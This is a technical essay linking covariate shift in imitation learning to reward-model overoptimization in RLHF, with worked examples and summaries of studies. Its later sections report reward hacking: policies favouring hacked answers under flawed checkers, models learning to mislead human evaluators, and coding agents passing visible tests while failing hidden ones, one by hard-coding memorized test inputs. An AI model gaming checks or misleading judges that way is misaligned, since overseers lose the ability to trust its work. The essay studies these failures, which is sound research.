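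Access to the environment is essential. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) point out in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* that an earlier analysis of GAIL implicitly assumes the learner knows how actions lead to new states. Running the policy many times only approximates that knowledge. They also prove that even with it, no method can improve on MIMIC-MD's T^1.5 in the worst case for tasks with at least three states and an arbitrary deterministic expert.

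Swamy and colleagues show that standard methods for the reinforcement-learning step need on the order of A^T interactions in the worst case, where A is the number of actions. For two actions and T = 30, that is about a billion. They reduce this to a polynomial number by starting training episodes from states in the expert's recordings. But with this change, the worst-case loss is again proportional to T² times the training error, because a learner that starts from the expert's states gets less practice with the consequences of its own early mistakes. They therefore suggest mixing these starts with ordinary ones.

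### Starting from a better reward

Developers often clone the expert before adversarial training to save time, but the cloned policy tends to get worse as soon as adversarial training begins. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trace this to the initial reward function, which is usually random. Cloning shrinks the term in their loss bound that comes from the initial policy, but it does not reduce the term that comes from the initial reward. That second term is the true gap between the expert and the cloned policy minus the gap measured by the initial reward.

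They start instead from the reward log π_BC(a|s), where π_BC is the cloned policy. To see why this works, suppose the expert maximizes reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. Then

log π*(a|s) = r*(s, a) − V(s) + E[V(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and V(s) is the highest expected total of reward and bonus from state s onward. When these terms are added up over an episode, every V cancels except that of the first state, which does not depend on the policy. Differences in total reward between policies are therefore the same under log π* as under r*. The cloned policy approximates π*, so its logarithm is a reasonable first reward.

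With this start, the reward term shrinks as 1/(NK) for N demonstrations and K rounds, but it also contains the cloned policy's uniform coverage coefficient relative to the expert, which is infinite if the cloned policy reaches a state the expert never visits. The proofs cover only tasks with finitely many states. In eight simulated control tasks with three runs each, the method learned at least as fast as earlier adversarial methods, while cloning the policy alone made little difference.

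The initial reward matters mostly in the early rounds, because later comparisons with the expert's recordings correct it. RLHF normally has no recordings of the comparator, so a reward model that initially underrates good answers may keep underrating them.

### Refitting with human labels

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) refitted the reward model throughout training. They trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between video clips of one to two seconds. To test whether the timing of the labels mattered, they also ran a version that collected all comparisons at the beginning, using labels generated from the true reward, and it did poorly. In Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score, so the same volley could repeat indefinitely.

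Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model captured only part of the true reward. An untrained player seldom wins a point, so the early clips probably contained little information about scoring. If so, the reward model erred partly by underrating scoring, and refitting could correct this only because players still won points occasionally. For the robots, the team also adjusted a bonus for random behavior, because a policy may explore too little while its reward is changing.

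Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of refitting on language models, using a 410-million-parameter policy and 70-million-parameter reward models. A 7-billion-parameter gold model stood in for human judges and labeled responses to 1,000 prompts per round. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed from round to round, consistent with the no-regret argument. Policies that moved far from π_ref had negative gold scores after the first round, but their scores stayed positive after the fourth. Gains leveled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained.

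Training on the data from all rounds worked best, which matches DAgger's practice of keeping old data. The larger amount of data may explain this, since an equal-sized sample from all rounds did only slightly better than the latest round's data alone. Restarting the policy from π_ref in every round was the most reliable choice. Continuing from the latest policy often failed, because its outputs became less varied and it could not recover from earlier overoptimization. In those runs, the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round.

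This failure resembles the example with responses A and B, but the experiment does not show whether underrated answers caused it. Gold scores on the policy's own outputs can reveal overrated answers, but finding underrated ones requires good answers from another source. The combined dataset included some exploration data, since the first round's responses came from π_ref. By the fourth round, these made up only a quarter of the data, while Ross and Bagnell recommend half.

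Collecting new labels is expensive, so *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) reweights the old ones. The method multiplies each comparison's loss by the ratio of the response pair's probability under the current policy to its probability under π_ref, then refits the reward model and continues tuning the policy. When a 1-billion-parameter model was trained to write summaries, a gold model rated 73.6% of its summaries above the reference summaries after three rounds of this method, compared with 62.9% after ordinary training.

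Reweighting may account for little of this gain. The team raised the ratios to the power 0.001 to keep a few huge weights from dominating. As a result, even a pair that has become a million times more likely gets a weight of no more than about 1.014. The team also moved the KL penalty's reference point to the latest policy. In a separate single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three.

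Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with enough data, full reweighting finds the reward model in the class that best fits the current policy's outputs. They note that this does not guarantee an optimal policy. If the policy has stopped giving a response, full reweighting gives old comparisons involving that response almost no weight, even when they show that it is better.

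## Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

DAgger's no-regret argument also applies to refitted reward models because it works for any loss. Other parts of the comparison are less exact. The main terms correspond as follows, with copied policies measured by cost and optimized policies by reward.

| Copied policy | Learned reward | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| States the expert visits | Outputs of the reference policy | Same role in the inequalities, but the expert is also the comparator and π_ref usually isn't |
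| Density ratio between learner's and expert's states | Coverage coefficient C | Same mathematics |
| DAgger | Refitting on the current policy's outputs | Same argument for overrated outputs, none for underrated ones |
| Disagreement rate ε | Reward-model error ε_RM | Resemblance |
| Horizon T | Amount of optimization, such as N | Resemblance |
| Quadratic bound T²ε | None | No counterpart |

The coverage coefficient comes from the same change of measure in both fields, but Spencer and colleagues use the uniform version for imitation, while Huang and colleagues use the average version for rewards.

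The disagreement rate ε and the reward-model error ε_RM are on different scales. If a reward model is wrong by one point on a share p of the reference policy's answers and right on the rest, then p corresponds to ε, but ε_RM is √p. Making such errors ten times rarer therefore lowers ε_RM only by a factor of about 3.2.

### Authors who draw the parallel

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 research agenda, applies the idea of distribution shift to both the policy and the reward model. It judges the problem more severe for the reward model, partly because further training can sometimes repair a policy if the reward model is still intact. When there is an expert to copy, a policy can also help repair the reward model, since Xu and colleagues derive a starting reward from a cloned policy.

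In an Atari experiment reproduced in the agenda, Ibarz and others froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent's score under the reward model kept rising while its actual game score plummeted. This is consistent with the no-regret guarantee, which covers the policies used in the refitting but not a new agent that reaches other states.

A textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), calls the reward model's problem "the alignment analogue of covariate shift". It defines a *reward-model generalization gap* as the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the optimized policy's outputs. The description is apt, but a small gap does not imply low regret. The gap can be zero while the regret stays large if the reward model underrates a better answer that the policy never gives.

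Ackermann and colleagues also treat overoptimization as distribution shift. They argue that a reward model fitted to π_ref's answers remains wrong for the tuned policy even with unlimited data. Their claim applies when the model class is too limited to fit all answers at once, much like the Goldilocks regime in imitation learning. If the class contains the true reward and π_ref covers the tuned policy's answers, ordinary fitting converges to the right scores.

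The parallel is less reliable in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from a fixed dataset. It presents the contrast between T²ε and Tε as a warning about any policy trained on such data. But its version of the quadratic bound fails because it allows one policy to collect the states and another to supply the correct actions. Suppose every recorded driver turns left at a fork where the correct turn is right. A learner can fit the correct actions on all the recorded states, with zero training error, then turn right onto a road that nobody recorded and make a mistake at each of the remaining T − 1 steps.

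The bound assumes that the training states come from the same expert whose actions the learner copies. Preference data usually don't meet this condition, because π_ref generated the answers, while regret is measured against some better policy.

Learning a reward from an expert's demonstrations can move the problem of covariate shift from the policy to the reward model. *DITTO* (2023) notes that training a policy on its own episodes reduces the shift for the policy, but the learned reward may not generalize beyond the states the expert visited.

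### What limits the drift of a copied policy

If a copied policy has an error rate of ε per step, its probabilities of disagreeing with the expert add up to Tε over T steps, so its trajectory departs from the expert's with probability at most Tε. Foster and colleagues used this probability to revise the quadratic bound. For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, at least 90% of episodes contain no departure, and the probability of departure goes to zero as ε does.

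The same reasoning applies to an expert that acts partly at random, if ε is the average total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026), which analyzes language models trained on a teacher's text, gives a quadratic rate, L²ε for L steps, for the divergence between the student's and teacher's whole sequences. But the same reasoning shows that this divergence is at most Lε. For L = 100 and ε = 0.001, Lε is 0.1, while L²ε is 10, although total variation distance cannot exceed 1. Quadratic growth appears only in costs that keep accumulating after the student departs from the teacher.

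Reward optimization moves the policy even if the reward model is perfect. Suppose answers under π_ref have true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, and r̂ equals r* everywhere. The distribution of best-of-100 answers then has a total variation distance of about 0.95 from π_ref and a coverage coefficient of about 50. This shift is intended, since the answers are better. An accurate reward model therefore does not keep the policy near the data, whereas an accurate copy of the expert stays near the expert's states.

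A bound on regret therefore cannot depend on ε_RM alone unless something limits the optimizer. Suppose the comparator is π_ref itself, with an average reward of 0.45, and r̂ is exact on every answer π_ref gives. If r̂ also scores a worthless answer that π_ref never gives at 1, full optimization switches to that answer, and the regret is 0.45 even though ε_RM is zero. In imitation learning, a copied policy reaches unfamiliar states only by making mistakes in familiar ones, whereas an optimizer can reach unfamiliar answers even when r̂ has no error on familiar ones.

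### Making the errors ten times rarer

On the cliff path, reducing the learner's error rate tenfold cuts its loss about tenfold. Best-of-N also improves when flawed answers become ten times rarer, but increasing N undoes that benefit.

| Error rate on the cliff, or share of flawed answers | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a 100-step walk | 4.9 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Average true reward of best-of-1,000 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
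| N at which the true reward falls to 0.33 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Average true reward as N grows without limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two examples have nearly identical formulas. A walker on the cliff path falls within T steps with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^T, and N draws include a flawed answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. In both cases, a tenfold cut in the error rate (ε or p) barely changes the overall probability if the number of steps or draws (T or N) also grows tenfold.

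In best-of-N sampling, the developer chooses the exponent, N, and may raise it as long as the score under r̂ keeps improving, whereas in imitation learning the task fixes the exponent, the path length. A tenfold increase in N also looks small in KL divergence, because the usual upper bound for best-of-N rises only from 5.9 to 8.2 nats between N = 1,000 and N = 10,000. Making the flaw ten times rarer therefore delays the same collapse by about 2.3 nats.

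### Selecting the errors that flatter

Liu and colleagues point out in their statistical survey of RLHF that the error at the answer the optimizer picks matters more than the average error over the training data. They define the error as true utility minus predicted reward and write that optimization concentrates where this error is large and positive. It should be large and negative, because optimization favors answers whose scores are too high. Under their definition, a positive error means that the answer is better than its score.

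This preference follows from the definition of overrating as Ĵ − J. When optimization changes the policy,

rise in overrating = rise in score + fall in true reward.

Optimizing a policy against a learned reward model normally does not lower the score the model gives it, so when true reward falls, the model's overestimate grows by at least as much. Training a policy to imitate a driver does not similarly favor harmful mistakes over harmless ones. A van trained this way makes mistakes on images that are rare or hard to interpret, and how much harm they do depends on the road. The quadratic bound covers the worst case, in which the mistakes do as much harm as possible.

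Overrating an answer doesn't always cause regret. Suppose 100 answers are equally good, and their scores contain independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest score is too high by about 0.25 on average. A developer who picks the answer with that score would be wrong about how good it is, but no other answer would have been better.

Harm can also arise without much distribution shift. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that a reward model may have large errors near the starting distribution, which optimization can exploit by concentrating probability where they occur. For example, suppose half of π_ref's answers are concise, with a true reward and score of 0.6 each, and half are padded, with a true reward of 0.4 and a score of 0.8. Always giving padded answers raises the average score from 0.7 to 0.8 but lowers the average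 true reward from 0.5 to 0.4.

The density ratio in this example never exceeds 2, and ε_RM is 0.28, so an ordinary test against reliable grades would have revealed the problem. Covariate shift explains failures that such tests miss, but here the reward model needs to be better even on the original data.

### Failure with a single decision

The horizon T has no direct counterpart in these examples, because best-of-N can fail even when T = 1. The quadratic bound has two factors of T, and N corresponds only to the one that counts the chances to make a mistake. Best-of-N returns one answer, so a flawed answer can lose the reward only once, and the expected loss from flaws is at most proportional to Np. The closest match in imitation learning is a task that succeeds or fails only at the end, where the bound is Tε.

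The measure of optimization pressure depends on the optimizer. It is 1/β for a KL-regularized policy and training time for policy gradient. No fixed formula converts one measure into another, so no single number can replace T.

Answer length can still affect the bound through the coverage coefficient, C. A language model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for each token. If the tuned policy chooses each token independently, with an average coverage coefficient of 1.01 per token, the coefficient for an answer of T tokens is 1.01^T, or about 21,000 for 1,000 tokens and 440 million for 2,000. With ε_RM = 0.001, the bound √C · ε_RM rises from 0.14 to 21, which is useless if rewards lie between 0 and 1. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* explains that the same product can give importance-weighted estimates very high variance over long episodes.

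The actual loss may not grow as the bound does. If the tuned policy changes only harmless wording, the density ratio can be enormous while the reward model remains accurate. An imitation policy's loss can likewise be far below T²ε, but that bound depends only on the task's length T and the error rate ε.

### People's judgments of unfamiliar answers

DAgger relies on an expert who knows what to do in the states the learner reaches. For refitted reward models, this means that people must be able to judge the optimized policy's answers correctly. Let h(y) be the average grade people give to answer y. The overrating then splits into

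E[r̂ − h] + E[h − r*],

with both averages over the current policy's answers. Refitting shrinks the first term. The second stays the same unless the grading improves or the policy changes. If people give 0.8 to a persuasive but worthless answer, refitting teaches the reward model to give it 0.8 too, and optimization has no reason to abandon it.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested whether an imperfect training reward could cause such persuasion by comparing models trained on one with models trained on an oracle reward, which measured the intended outcome directly. People evaluated answers to 160 questions. With the oracle reward, correctness improved, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. With the imperfect reward, approval and the rate at which people accepted wrong answers both rose much more.

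In question answering, the oracle reward gave no credit for better explanations, so the model's explanations were often unconvincing and people tended to mark the answers as unsure. In programming, people became more confident and better calibrated. The comparison is small, but it suggests that people can both accept persuasive wrong answers and doubt correct ones that are poorly explained.

Human experts also make labeling mistakes in imitation learning, as the drone pilots did, but the training did not reward the drone for reaching places where pilots made mistakes. In RLHF, an answer that fools the judge earns a higher score, so the policy produces more such answers for the judge to score.

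The policy also influences the reward model, because it generates the answers on which the next reward model trains. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) therefore treats repeated refitting as a game. Its remedy is a penalty based on how sensitive the reward model's parameters are to retraining on the policy's outputs. DAgger's guarantee allows the learner to influence its own training data, but not whether the labels are correct.

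It could help to ask people about answers or states that the policy has not yet produced. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* suggests generating hypothetical scenarios for this purpose, but warns that videos of unfamiliar states might omit important details or be incomprehensible. It describes ordinary-language descriptions as more feasible.

### The same errors under different optimizers

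The quadratic bound applies to any policy with disagreement rate ε, whatever algorithm produced it. But the same errors in a learned reward can do more damage under one optimizer than another, as Shang and colleagues show for policy gradient.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies a related case in training with automatic checkers and derives conditions under which policy updates favor hacked responses over correct ones that earn the same reward. One condition follows from the logit formula for policy gradient. Suppose a policy starts with probabilities of 5% for a correct answer, 10% for a hacked one and 85% for a third answer, and the checker gives the first two a reward of 1 and the third 0.

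| Method, at an average score of about 0.9 | Correct answer | Hacked answer |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-14, with random tie-breaking | 30% | 60% |
| KL-regularized optimum | 30% | 60% |
| Policy gradient | 11% | 79% |

Best-of-N and the KL-regularized optimum keep the original two-to-one ratio because they treat answers with equal scores alike. Policy gradient raises each answer's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the answer that starts out more likely increases its lead. All three methods raise the share of correct answers above the initial 5%, but with the same checker, the first two produce nearly three times as many correct answers as policy gradient.

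Some of the damage nevertheless comes from the reward itself. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes how a scorer that favors longer outputs can cause the same failure through weight updates, selection among candidates or changes to the prompt. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that combining several reward models reduces overoptimization in both best-of-N sampling and PPO, a common policy-gradient method. If the same remedy helps with both, errors specific to individual reward models are probably part of the cause.

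Coding agents provide a test outside these simple models. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, each with a written specification and visible tests. Hidden tests checked whether features that worked separately also worked together, as the specification required. The paper measured reward hacking as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

The three search methods compared were linear search, which refines one program repeatedly and returns the last version; Autoresearch, which also refines one program but keeps the version with the best visible score; and AIDE, which branches from high-scoring versions. The search method affected the gap, but the effect depended on the agent. The gap was largest under Autoresearch with Codex and under AIDE with OpenCode, while with Claude Code all three gaps were between about 43 and 48 points. The Codex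 result alone therefore doesn't show that keeping the best-scoring version widens the gap.

### Agents with long tasks and learned rewards

An agent that works through a long task can suffer from both kinds of error. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) applies Ross and colleagues' analysis to language-model agents because an early mistake changes the information on which later decisions depend. The analysis still applies when the agent has memory, since the state can include its whole transcript. But the quadratic bound depends on ε, the rate at which the agent disagrees with the expert it copies, and an agent trained on rewards alone has no expert.

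The two errors can still be combined in a simple model. Suppose an agent makes a mistake with probability 0.001 at each step and never gets back to familiar states. From the mistake onward, each step has a further probability of 0.001 of producing something that makes the reward model give the whole failed episode the highest possible score. The share of such episodes is

1 − (1 + 0.001 · T) · 0.999^T.

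About 0.5% of attempts are overrated failures for T = 100, and about 26% are for T = 1,000. A task ten times as long has more than 50 times the rate of these failures, because there are more chances to make a mistake and more time for it to lead to an overrated result. Selection then raises the rate to about 61% for best-of-200 on the short task and about 60% for best-of-3 on the long one.

The model is pessimistic in that real agents may recover from mistakes. It may also be too optimistic, because training can teach an agent to enter overrated states on purpose. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) suggests that exploitation may become more pronounced in long tasks, where a sequence of intermediate actions can replace a single shortcut, but leaves the question to future work.

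Evidence from long runs does not fit a model of independent errors well. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-horizon agents, discusses Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs in which it collapses into a loop and rarely recovers. These collapses are not clearly correlated with the context window filling up. This pattern resembles the cliff path, where most walks incur no loss and a few incur a large one, although we can't tell from the benchmark whether rewards used in training contributed.

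Zhao and colleagues found that the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests grows with the size of the program. The gap's 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. More search did not reliably close the gap.

Test coverage is a likely reason. Short tasks averaged 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of code and long tasks averaged 54 for 45,600 lines, so tests per thousand lines fell from about ten to just over one. Large programs also have many more interactions between features, which the visible tests do not check. However, program size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap, and some small tasks were difficult for other reasons.

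These results are only indirect evidence about learned rewards, since the visible score came from a fixed set of tests and the agents searched for programs without updating their weights. The gap also combines two kinds of failure. An agent may make an early design mistake that prevents its features from working together, or it may write code only to pass the visible tests. Weaker models had larger gaps, which could reflect either kind. At least one case was clearly the second kind, in which an agent asked for a compiler wrote 2,900 lines that looked up memorized test inputs in a table.
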